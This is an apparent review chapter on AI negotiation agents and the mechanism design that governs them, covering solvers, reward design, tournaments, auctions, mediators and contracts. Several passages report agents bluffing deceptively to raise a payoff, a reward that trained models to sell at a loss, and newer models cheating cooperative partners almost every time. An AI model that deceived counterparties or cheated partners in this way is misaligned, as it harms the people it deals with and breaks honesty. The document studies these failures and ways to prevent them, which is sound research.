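More recent agents often let the solver set the terms of an offer. One such agent, ASTRA, combines linear programming, a standard method for finding the best option under constraints, with a model of the opponent and a tit-for-tat rule for concessions. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) reports that ASTRA achieves competitive utility for its own side but walks away from a noticeable share of negotiations.

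The most detailed recent account is Arnold's *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026). GLEE is a competition in which agents play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against people and other programs. In Arnold's agent, a solver computes every number and a language model writes the accompanying messages.

In the bargaining games, the solver uses a version of Rubinstein's result that allows the two sides to differ in patience. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractions of value that the proposer and the responder keep after a round's delay, the proposer's share is

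(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

When both are 0.9, this gives the 53 per cent from Rubinstein's original case. But the agent does not know δ₂, so it assigns a probability to each of many possible values and adjusts these probabilities by comparing the opponent's actual demands with the demands each value would imply.

In one live game, a single odd demand raised the agent's estimate of δ₂ from 0.819 to 0.92. If its own δ were 0.9, this would reduce the share it asked for from 69 to 47 per cent. Arnold therefore made the agent change its estimates more slowly. He also limited its demands to between 30 and 70 per cent of the total, because the formula gives everything to a side that seems to lose nothing by waiting.

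The persuasion games revealed another weakness in the solver's formula, which assumes that buyers forget earlier rounds. Suppose half of a seller's products are good. A good one is worth $14 to the buyer, a bad one is worth $2, and the price is $10. Under the formula, the seller recommends every good product and half of the bad ones. Two thirds of the recommended products are then good, so a recommended product is worth exactly $10 on average and the buyer has no reason to refuse. But live buyers remembered earlier rounds, and a single exposed bluff could stop them from buying for the rest of the game. Arnold therefore limited bluffing in the first three rounds and stopped it after three refusals in a row. A solver that maximises one side's payoff will produce deceptive strategies whenever they increase that payoff, so a developer who wants an honest agent has to add honesty as a constraint.

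The agent finished 55th of 198 teams. Its best ratings were slightly below the field's median in bargaining and persuasion, and above it in negotiation. In 13,200 simulated games, it did best against rational opponents and worse against opponents that departed from the theory. Removing its estimates of the opponent barely changed its results in bargaining and negotiation, but improved its average score in persuasion from 0.269 to 0.312. This test kept the solvers, so it does not show how the same language model would have done without them.

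The design also requires the message to match the calculated move. In TERMS-Bench, a language model puts the opponent's moves into words, and its prompt instructs it to repeat the exact price, change nothing about the action and add no new information.

### Training on negotiated results

Training requires a score for every negotiation, and free conversation makes that score hard to calculate. A buyer who writes "I saw one like this for $70" could be making an offer or commenting on the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by separating binding offers from talk. An agent makes an offer with one software command, accepts or rejects with another, and sends messages with a third. Other commands let it look up past prices or quit. A program can calculate both sides' surplus without interpreting any text.

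Besides running their tournament, Bergemann and colleagues used this environment to train two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, as it negotiated with itself. They then learned by reinforcement, bargaining against GPT-4.1. A model played each scenario eight times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score was

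R = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each component ranges from 0 to 1. Format is the fraction of messages that contain a valid command, and execution is the fraction of those commands that run successfully. The consistency score drops when a model accepts a worse offer than one it rejected earlier, or proposes terms worse than ones the opponent has already rejected. The last component is the model's share of the surplus if it makes a deal, and 0 otherwise.

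Imitation generally taught the models to hold out for better terms, but reinforcement then taught them to close deals. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model won 22.4 per cent of the surplus at first, 40.8 per cent after imitation and 20.4 per cent after reinforcement. As a seller, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97.3 per cent of the possible deals at first, 49.3 per cent after imitation and 99.0 per cent after reinforcement.

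Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the score. Suppose a seller who needs at least $60 for a bicycle meets a buyer who will pay at most $50. The seller's surplus share is 0 whether it walks away or sells for $50 and loses $10. The score therefore doesn't penalize selling at a loss, and in other negotiations the model can earn more than 0 only by closing a deal. Against o3-mini, when the buyer's limit was below the seller's, the 8-billion-parameter seller sold at a loss in 6.5 per cent of negotiations after reinforcement, compared with 0.25 per cent after imitation.

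An explicit penalty for losses would be an obvious correction. Reinforcement learning is not the problem, since it also produced the Qwen buyer that outscored GPT-5.4. But Bergemann and colleagues' score rewards only the model's own share, so a developer who wanted fair agreements would also have to reward the other side's gains.

### Steering a generative model towards a fair division

The fourth design is a neutral adviser that suggests a division to both sides. Singh and colleagues built theirs from a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until something like its training examples remains. Here the result is a pair of utilities, one for each negotiator.

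Simply imitating past deals would not be enough, because people often settle for agreements that leave much of the surplus unclaimed. Singh and colleagues therefore add a correction during the last part of the process. At each step, the model estimates the final utilities, and a formula penalises the estimate on three grounds:

- a product of gains below that of the Nash solution
- a utility below a party's disagreement point
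- waste, measured by the distance from the efficient agreements

The system then adjusts the estimate slightly to reduce the total penalty. For the agents dividing goods A and B, this should move an estimate of (350, 150) towards the Nash solution of (400, 200).

Singh and colleagues prove that with large enough penalties, the estimate becomes individually rational after a finite number of steps. They give no comparable guarantee that it will be close to the Nash solution. On their measure of closeness, the guided model did much worse on human negotiations over camping supplies than on synthetic problems, but it still beat versions without guidance by 20 to 60 percentage points.

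Singh's later paper has a different goal, because when items are indivisible, the Nash solution can give one side less than a proportional share and leave the two sides with very unequal utilities. The new system also reads the negotiators' dialogue for clues about their preferences. Its corrections steer each side above its fallback utility, towards a proportional share, and to within 0.15 of the other side's utility, on a scale where the whole collection is worth 1. At least 99.7 per cent of its suggestions were individually rational. Compared with the Nash solution, average shortfalls from a proportional share were up to 70 times smaller, at no more than 0.009, and total utility was at most 3 per cent lower.

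However, the system generates utilities rather than a list of who gets what, and those utilities may not match any real division. Suppose two colleagues want the only office with a window. Each values the office at 1 and moving to another department at 0.3. The system can suggest 0.5 for both, but whoever doesn't get the office gets 0 and would rather move. An exact search would report that no acceptable division exists, which is more useful here than a suggestion, although Singh counts it as an advantage that the system always returns one. Singh found that converting suggestions into real divisions caused negligible problems, but tested this only where failure to agree was worth nothing to either side.

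### A tournament of nine engines and nine language models

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) describes a tournament in which several of these designs competed in a simulated road freight market, where carriers move goods for shippers. Most of the team work at the AI lab of Freight Technologies, a logistics company.

Each shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets up to six turns. Agents may never take back a concession, and an illegal offer forfeits that negotiation. A stable-matching procedure like Gale and Shapley's then decides which agreed deals go ahead. Shippers prefer the cheapest carrier and carriers prefer the highest-paying shipper, so an agent can negotiate an excellent price and still lose the deal to a rival.

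All nine engines competed on both sides. A carrier's margin is the price it gets minus the route's reference price, and the match rate is how often it wins a job. These results come from a market with equal numbers on both sides, except for the column on scarce shippers:

| Engine | How it chooses a price | Carrier's margin | Carrier's match rate | Match rate with scarce shippers | Shipper's profit |
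|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | Imitates OPT2, with a separate model for accepting | $99 | 79% | 62% | $1,039 |
| RL | Reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations | $90 | 62% | 16% | $1,125 |
| OPT2 | OPT plus a forecast of the other side's offers | $84 | 80% | 69% | $1,056 |
| OPT | Maximises expected gain | $80 | 79% | 76% | $1,083 |
| IS | Tests candidate prices against random guesses of the other side's limit | $71 | 69% | 23% | $1,069 |
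| ML | Imitates OPT2's offers | $46 | 89% | 86% | $1,064 |
| RL2 | Reinforcement learning with rivals present | $29 | 92% | 92% | $788 |
| RV | R plus an estimate of the value of waiting | −$22 | 92% | 89% | $1,067 |
| R | A fixed schedule of concessions | −$46 | 93% | 94% | $1,094 |

For each possible price, OPT multiplies the price's value by its estimated chance of acceptance, then adds the value of continuing to bargain multiplied by the chance of refusal. It offers the price with the highest total. OPT2 also looks for a trend in the other side's offers. If a shipper has offered $1,000, $1,040 and $1,080, OPT2 forecasts $1,120 next. Both engines look for a good response to an estimate of the other side's behavior, rather than computing an equilibrium.

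The top four carriers were statistically tied, so the tournament has no single winner, but it shows how an engine can succeed in one setting and fail in another. RL beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but won only 16 per cent of its possible jobs when shippers were scarce. It had trained without rivals, so it had never lost an agreed deal to a cheaper one. RL2 trained with rivals and kept winning jobs, but at poor prices. The input describing its other negotiations never changed during training, so RL2 never learned to use it. As a shipper, it opened close to the highest price it could pay, and carriers accepted at once.

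In separate, smaller markets, nine language models each played both roles against R, OPT2 and ML2 over 40 simulated days. OPT2 and ML2, the strongest hand-designed and learned engines among the carriers, won 32 of their 36 comparisons with the language models by a statistically significant margin, and the other four were inconclusive. Against the simple R engine, the language models lost ten comparisons and won four, with four inconclusive. Two of the four wins came from models that often failed to trade, because a carrier without a job scores 0, which is better than R's average loss.

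These results are weak evidence about current models. The nine models tested were Llama, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models from 2024 and early 2025, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They ran in compressed form on a desktop computer with one graphics card and a 90-second limit per reply. The largest DeepSeek model won a match on only 2.5 per cent of days because it usually ran out of time. A smaller one forfeited a negotiation after trying three times to accept an offer in the wrong format. The engines also had an advantage because ML2 had learned from OPT2's negotiations against the same kinds of engines that served as counterparts here.

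The best language model in the tournament, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was already competitive in one role. As a shipper it made an average profit of $1,264, compared with $1,163 for R, $1,149 for OPT2 and $1,118 for ML2, though the differences were not significant. The tournament is therefore good evidence for adding a pricing engine to a small, cheap model, but it can't show whether the strongest models need one because it didn't include them.

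### From an open conversation to a game

The freight engines were easy to set up because every move was a price and the simulator supplied the limits and payoffs. For ordinary conversation, someone must first define the solver's moves, and even a short list produces a large game tree. With four tones to choose from, there are 4,096 possible sequences of instructions for six messages and over a million for ten, before counting different wordings of each message.

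The list may also omit the best move. If the list for a bicycle sale contains only instructions about price, the solver will never suggest adding a lock. Gemp and colleagues partly address this with a method that generates new instructions, tests them against the current equilibrium and adds the one with the highest payoff. They acknowledge that repeating this a finite number of times can never cover everything people might say.

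Bergemann and colleagues' commands avoid the problem by making only a small part of the negotiation binding and leaving the rest as talk. This works well when the parties are negotiating a price, but less well when they might invent new terms. Language models could also write the description of the game. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a study of classic games in which a model did this and a search program then chose the moves. In most of the games, that combination beat a model that chose moves directly. Unlike a negotiation between strangers, however, classic games have complete written rules.

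### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose their moves at random. His proof does not provide a fast way to find one. In the mid-2000s, computer scientists showed that finding an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, even with only two players. Problems in this class always have a solution, but most researchers doubt that any method can find one quickly in every case. They think finding the equilibrium with the highest total utility is even harder.

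Two-player games of pure conflict are an exception, because linear programming solves them efficiently. Negotiations aren't games of pure conflict, since both sides lose if they fail to agree. Adding parties also makes the game much bigger. If ten agents each choose among ten offers, a full table of payoffs has ten billion entries.

These results concern the worst cases, and a computer can solve many small games instantly. For larger games, developers often accept a weaker solution. Outside two-player games of pure conflict, the method that Gemp and colleagues used is guaranteed to approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no party would gain by committing in advance to a single alternative. Because this requirement is looser than that of a Nash equilibrium, they separately measured how much a player could still gain by deviating.

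Computing the Nash bargaining solution means maximising one quantity instead of finding strategies that are best responses to each other. Singh notes that the time for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of issues. Two parties can divide 10 indivisible items in 1,024 ways, but 40 items in more than a trillion. Good optimisation programs don't need to check every division, though, and Singh and colleagues describe solvers for such problems as mature. In everyday negotiations over a few items, finding out what people want will usually be harder than calculating the solution.

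### Models that don't play the move they could work out

An agent may have the right information but not act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, as they played repeated games with two possible moves. They trained probes, which are simple statistical tools, to read the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activity. The probes' readings were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked about the opponent.

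Sobotka and colleagues then calculated the best response to each reading. In about 95 per cent of games, these responses would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's choices closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play, although its internal activity contained enough information to close almost all the rest. In one example game from the paper, move B earns 7.9 or 9.6 points and move A earns 4.2 or 4.4. B is better whatever the opponent does, yet the player chose A in rounds 2 and 8.

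The prompt allowed the models to reply only with a letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Stronger models that can reason in writing may play better. Adding the decoded information to the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

Cosentino and colleagues found a similar gap in agents that did reason at length. In some of their car sales, the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer cared about. The seller usually identified those priorities correctly and early in its reasoning. But the buyer did better and the seller did worse than in sales where neither side had such a list. The seller used the information to please the buyer without asking for enough in return.

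This favours designs in which the solver's move is binding and the language model only explains it. Arnold's agent worked that way, so it always followed the solver's answer. But it could not detect when that answer was wrong, such as when the formula called for bluffing to buyers who remembered the last bluff. Arnold had to find these cases by replaying finished games and write a separate safeguard for each one.

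## Can the rules of the interaction supply the guarantees?

Prompts, solvers and training all require access to the agent. A marketplace operator rarely has that access, because the agents belong to other people, who can change the underlying models at any time. But the operator does control which offers count, who wins and who pays. Mechanism design is the choice of such rules so that agents acting in their own interest produce a good outcome. One set of rules can cover every agent that joins, including those built later.

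Relying on agents to cooperate voluntarily is a weak alternative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games that, like the collectors' swap by post, reward cheating. Without special rules, the newer models cheated almost every time. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated, and it lost all its users in a simulation where users moved to whichever model earned the most.

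### A second-price auction

In a sealed second-price auction, every bidder submits one hidden bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents want an hour on a fast computer, which is worth $40, $65 and $90 to their principals. If they bid those amounts, the agent that bid $90 wins, pays $65 and gains $25.

No agent can do better with a different bid. If the winner bids $70, it still pays $65, and if it bids $60, it loses the hour and the $25 gain. The agent with the $65 value can win only by bidding more than $90, and it would then pay $90 and lose $25.

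The argument works for any numbers. Let p be the highest bid among a bidder's rivals. The bidder either wins and pays p or loses and pays nothing. Its own bid determines which happens but doesn't affect p. It wants to win if its value is above p and lose if its value is below p, and bidding its true value always achieves this. The auction is therefore strategy-proof, and a bidder doesn't need to predict its rivals.

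If winners paid their own bids, the agent with the $90 value would want to bid just over $65. It would have to guess what the others were bidding, and a bad guess could give the hour to someone who values it less.

### Charging each party for the loss it causes

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, extends this idea to other decisions. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in papers from 1961 to 1973. Each party reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it in money, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total. Party i then pays

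(the highest total the others could have had without i) − (the total the others get from the chosen outcome)

In the auction, the other two agents could have had $65 of value if the winner had not taken part. They get nothing because it did, so the winner pays $65.

Suppose the three calendar agents use VCG, and their principals value the days as follows:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
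| Asha | $10 | $9 | $1 |
| Ben | $0 | $10 | $6 |
| Carla | $5 | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $15 | $19 | $17 |

These preferences produce a cycle under majority voting, but Tuesday has the highest total value. Without Asha, the other two would have met on Thursday and got $16 of value. They get $10 on Tuesday, so Asha pays $6. Ben also pays $6, because Asha and Carla get $9 on Tuesday but would have got $15 on Monday without him. Carla doesn't change the result, so she pays nothing.

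If Asha's agent claimed that Monday was worth $15 to her, Monday would win, but she would pay $11 for a day worth $10. Lying can't help because a party's final gain equals its true value for the chosen outcome plus the values the others reported for it, minus an amount that its own report can't affect. An honest report makes the mechanism choose the outcome that maximises this total.

VCG avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by using payments. This works only if everyone can pay and a dollar is worth the same to a party whatever the outcome. Each party must also know its own values and act alone.

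The payments can also exceed the gain from a better decision. Asha and Ben pay $12 in total, and the group cannot simply hand the money back, because refunds would give people a new reason to misreport. If the money goes to an outsider, the three are left with a total benefit of $7. Choosing a day at random would have given them $17 on average, with no payments.

Larger problems are harder to describe, since ten items can form 1,023 bundles and an agent might have to value every one. When a buyer's and a seller's price limits are private, no mechanism can in general secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. VCG also does nothing to make the result equal, since it gives the computer to whoever would pay most, who may simply be the richest.

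### Rules written as message formats

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in April 2025, lets one organisation's agents find other agents, give them tasks and negotiate with them. More than 150 organisations have adopted it. It standardises how messages travel, but it doesn't make the resulting deals efficient or fair. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose adding bargaining and auction rules to its message format.

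In the bargaining format, an offer must state the turn number, the share of each good the sender wants, and a fixed deadline. In the auction format, bids go only to the auctioneer, and each comes with a code computed from the bid. The code must match the bid that the bidder later reveals, so nobody can change a bid late. The auctioneer must charge the VCG price.

A checker sits between the agents. If a message breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, the checker adds a note and passes it on.

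Such rules are easy to get wrong. Under one rule as written, the two agents' latest demands may not add up to more than the whole of any good, so an agent that opens by demanding everything leaves the other nothing to ask for. Another rule requires an explanation from any agent whose offers get worse for itself two turns in a row, although bargainers normally concede this way.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the approach on two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion at a time. In the bargaining task, two copies of a model divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued one good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, with opposite favourites. The best division is worth 400 in total, and halving both goods gives 300, or 75 per cent. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations:

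| Model | Rules | Agreements | Efficiency when agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 | Format only | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 | Format and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format only | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

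The structured format brought agreement to 100 per cent, but the true improvement was smaller than the table shows. Albayaydh and Zhao read Llama 3.1's three failed negotiations without rules and found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed. Counting these raises the agreement rate without rules from 90 per cent to about 97.

The agreements were often little better than splitting everything equally. A format can make an offer clear, but it doesn't help an agent notice that both sides would gain from a trade. The checker made results more consistent, especially for Llama 3.1, but barely changed their average. It also can't detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message follows the format.

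In the auction task, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. Both models gave the item to the right bidder in all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 bid 90 only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

Albayaydh and Zhao correctly conclude that a strategy-proof mechanism doesn't guarantee truthful agents. Llama 3.1's bidding errors didn't affect its result here, though, because every bid above 65 wins at a price of 65. They would have mattered if the competition had been closer. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival's bid of 80, and a bid of 100 would have beaten a rival's bid of 95 but paid 5 more than the item was worth. An operator who checks only who wins would not notice the problem until the agent faced closer competition.

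In the third task, three agents had to divide five indivisible chores with private costs. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials, and that division was only 52.2 per cent efficient. This is weak evidence about rules in general, because all three agents had to approve exactly the same assignment within six rounds, and a programming error imposed the strict message format even in the trials meant to have no rules. The researchers also ran out of computing quota before they could test the other conditions.

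### Making the best move obvious

Some mechanisms are easier to play well than others. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the sealed auction with an ascending one, in which the price rises in small steps and each agent only decides whether to stay or leave. The last agent remaining wins and pays the price at which its final rival left, so honest play gives essentially the same result as in the sealed auction.

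But the reasoning is simpler in the ascending auction. Suppose the price is $50 and the computer is worth $90 to an agent. If it leaves now, it gets nothing. If it stays and plans to leave at $90, the worst it can get is also nothing, so staying is safe. In the sealed auction, an honest bid of $90 might lose and gain nothing, while a bid of $70 might win at a very low price. To see that $90 is still the better bid, the agent has to compare the two bids separately for each set of rival bids. Economists call the ascending auction obviously strategy-proof because it doesn't require this comparison.

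Zhu and colleagues drew values from $0 to $49 and tested four older models. These were the average differences between a model's bid and its true value:

| Model | Sealed auction | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In a separate task, agents ranked schools under a strategy-proof matching procedure based on Gale and Shapley's. A short explanation of why honest rankings are safe reduced the average ranking error from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. But prompts to plan through the procedure's rounds or think about the other participants' beliefs made play worse overall. Prompting an agent to reason strategically can therefore hurt its performance when the mechanism already makes such reasoning unnecessary.

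Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes. More capable models already play almost truthfully in these tasks, so simpler rules matter most for less capable agents.

### Bidders that learn from experience

Many agents bid in the same kind of auction thousands of times and adjust to the results. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies simple algorithms that do this by shifting probability towards bids that would have earned more in the past. Two users tell their algorithms what an item is worth, and the algorithms compete in a long series of second-price auctions.

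Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5. The bidder with the higher value learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The other then earns nothing whether it bids 0.5 or 0.1, so it never learns to prefer bidding its true value. It keeps bidding a range of lower amounts, and the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

This gives users a reason to lie to their own agents, even though the second-price auction is strategy-proof for people who bid directly. If both users report honestly, one with a value of 0.4 always loses to a rival with 0.5. If the first user instead claims a value of 1, the agent always wins and pays less than 0.4 on average. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, the same algorithms end up paying close to the second-highest value, and users gain nothing by misreporting.

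The original theorem still holds, because no single bid does better than a truthful one. But it doesn't imply that a learning process will find the truthful bid when other bids do equally well. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), a companion paper, warns that even a strategy that is strictly best in the original game may not be best for people who play through learning agents. According to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), bidders who use learning agents can drive the seller's revenue to zero if they can also pay each other.

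The problem depends on how the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan note that similar agents do reach truthful bidding if they first spend long enough bidding at random. A language model whose training covered the theory can bid its value from the start. An operator should therefore test a mechanism with the agents that will use it, and again when those agents change.

### Mediators that parties can authorise

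In game theory, a mediator is a trusted party that helps players reach a better outcome without forcing them to accept its help. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008) describes a mediator that acts for any player who authorises it. The players know in advance exactly what it will do.

For the two collectors, the mediator could promise to send both items if both collectors authorise it, and to send junk on behalf of a collector who authorises it alone. One collector's payoffs would then be:

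| Collector's choice | Other sends the item | Other sends junk | Other authorises the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the item | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Send junk | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Authorise the mediator | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Authorising the mediator is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than sending junk if the other collector also authorises it. If both authorise it, each gets 1 and neither gains by backing out. It is still an equilibrium for both to send junk, because a collector gains nothing by being the only one to authorise the mediator. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) showed in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a mediator can learn alongside the agents.

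Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, apply mediation to an earlier decision, namely which agent to deploy. In their example, two firms will negotiate a contract through agents. Each chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Firm 2 can also add a market-price tool that strengthens its bargaining position. Firm 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

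| | Firm 1: strong | Firm 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2: strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Firm 2: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Firm 2: strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Firm 2: cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Firm 1 always does better with the cheap model, and firm 2 always does better with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would get more if they both used strong models without the tool.

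A mediator like the one in the swap could solve this. If both firms authorised it, it would deploy strong models without the tool. If only one did, the mediator would deploy that firm's selfish choice. Firm 1 would then get 3.91 by taking part and at most 3.90 by backing out, and firm 2 would get 4.23 instead of at most 3.90. Firm 1 gains so little that even a small fee would make it back out.

Madmon and Tennenholtz instead consider mediators that ban options, offer payments, recommend moves or control information. If a platform bans the tool, both firms choose cheap models. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but firm 2 falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Firm 1 gains 0.72, more than enough to compensate firm 2, but the ban does not require it to.

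Recommendations can make an outcome both fair and stable. Suppose two firms must choose a message format for their agents. If both choose free text, the first firm gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structured messages, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A mediator can toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both firms. Each firm then expects 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

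### Binding contracts

A contract changes the payoffs instead of acting for the parties. Suppose the two collectors agree that anyone who sends junk must pay the other 0.75. Cheating an honest partner now earns 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, less than the 1 from an honest swap. An honest collector who is cheated gets −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, more than the 0 each gets if both cheat. Honesty is therefore the better choice whatever the other collector does, and the same holds for any penalty above 0.5.

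*Get It in Writing* (2022) used such contracts with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one game, everyone benefits if somebody cleans up, but the cleaner gains nothing directly. The agents could propose payments that depended on what each of them did, and any agent could veto a proposal.

Tewolde and colleagues let language-model agents design the rules themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, the group chose one by approval voting, and the agents then decided whether to use it. The researchers also tested repeated play with the same partner and two reputation systems. On a scale where 0 means that everyone cheats and 1 that everyone cooperates, these were the average payoffs:

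| Rules | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with partners' own history | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

GPT-4o lowered the average for mediators because it often failed to authorise one even when doing so was clearly best. When simulated users again switched to the most successful models, cooperation grew under mediators and contracts, and average payoffs rose to about 1. The same competition had destroyed cooperation without these rules. In theory, cooperation is an equilibrium under the new rules, but so is everyone cheating and refusing to sign.

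How the agents write a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), six models each played a board game against copies of themselves. Players spent coloured chips to cross tiles of the same colour and often needed chips that only the other player had. They could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but without a contract they could break those promises. Contracts enforced by a program raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

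On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract in code and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many tiles as the coded ones, and both types usually left out something a player needed. But players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

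On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This result is fairer, but it gives the stronger player little reason to sign. Most of these figures come from a single game per board and model, and the models were not the strongest available.

### Markets with equal budgets

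Strategy-proof rules do not make up for differences in wealth. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or priority in a queue. An agent could also earn currency by giving way. For example, if two agents want the same holiday apartment, one could accept another place and spend the payment on something its user cares about more.

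The proposal builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's account of fair distribution. It aims for a form of envy-freeness in which no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets support this for the same reason as in the market for goods A and B.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that equal budgets may not be enough, because a better agent can bid more skilfully or get more out of the same resources. Anthropic's Project Deal gave every participant $100, and people with the stronger model still got better prices. A second-price rule would remove some of the benefit of clever bidding. But if currency carries over to later auctions, agents must still estimate its future value, and better agents will probably do so more accurately.

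The market also leaves out people who don't have an agent or don't want to use one. And an equal distribution may produce less total value than the best unequal one, a loss that economists call the price of fairness. The proposal has not had a trial that could show how large these problems would be.

### Who sets the rules, and who can leave?

A guarantee depends on the party that enforces it. In the computer auction, a dishonest auctioneer could invent a bid of $89 and raise the winner's price from $65 to $89. The invented bid would fit the message format that Albayaydh and Zhao propose. Conflicts of interest already exist in online advertising, where advertisers often bid through software supplied by the platform that sells the ad space.

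Letting the agents propose and vote on rules, as in *CoopEval*, gives the operator less power over the content of the rules, but someone must still enforce the payments and ensure that the mediator acts as promised. The agents' proposals also vary in quality. In two of the four games, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposals would have made it an equilibrium for every agent to authorise the mediator. The rate was lower in the other two games, where proposals by GPT-4o and one other model were likely to fail.

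Participants can also leave. Two agents can negotiate over Agent2Agent without adopting any bargaining rules, or settle the price somewhere else. A platform that bans the market-price tool may lose firm 2 to a competitor that allows it. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can do more harm than good and that some markets correct themselves. They suggest that a platform that does intervene could require every party to end up at least as well off as before. In their example, the ban would meet that condition if firm 1 also paid firm 2 at least 0.05.

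## What must agents know about preferences, and what if they hide them?

A strategy-proof mechanism removes the reason to lie, but an agent can still report the wrong preferences because it has misunderstood its principal. Asha's agent had to know that Monday was worth $10 to her before it could report that value to the VCG mechanism. Learning the other side's preferences is a separate problem, because the other side often gains by hiding them.

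### Learning what the principal wants

In Project Deal, Anthropic could ask people what prices they wanted. Taste in books is harder to put into words. For Project Swap, Anthropic had employees in six offices each bring a book to give away and chat with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. An agent then traded on each person's behalf. Participants also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare each agent's estimate of its principal's taste with that person's own ranking.

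Ten books make 45 pairs, and the agents put 61 per cent of them in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes that its principal would prefer the other's book. If each belief is right 61 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, both principals gain from only 37 per cent of such swaps, and both lose from 15 per cent. Real swaps probably go better, since an agent is most likely to put two books in the wrong order when its principal likes them about equally.

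Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants. A solver would probably have added little, because it would have worked from the same faulty rankings.

More questions would help, but they take up the principal's time. Ten books can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and each yes-or-no question can at best halve the possibilities, so a full ranking may take 22 questions. Even a full ranking doesn't give the agent the utilities that the bargaining solutions need.

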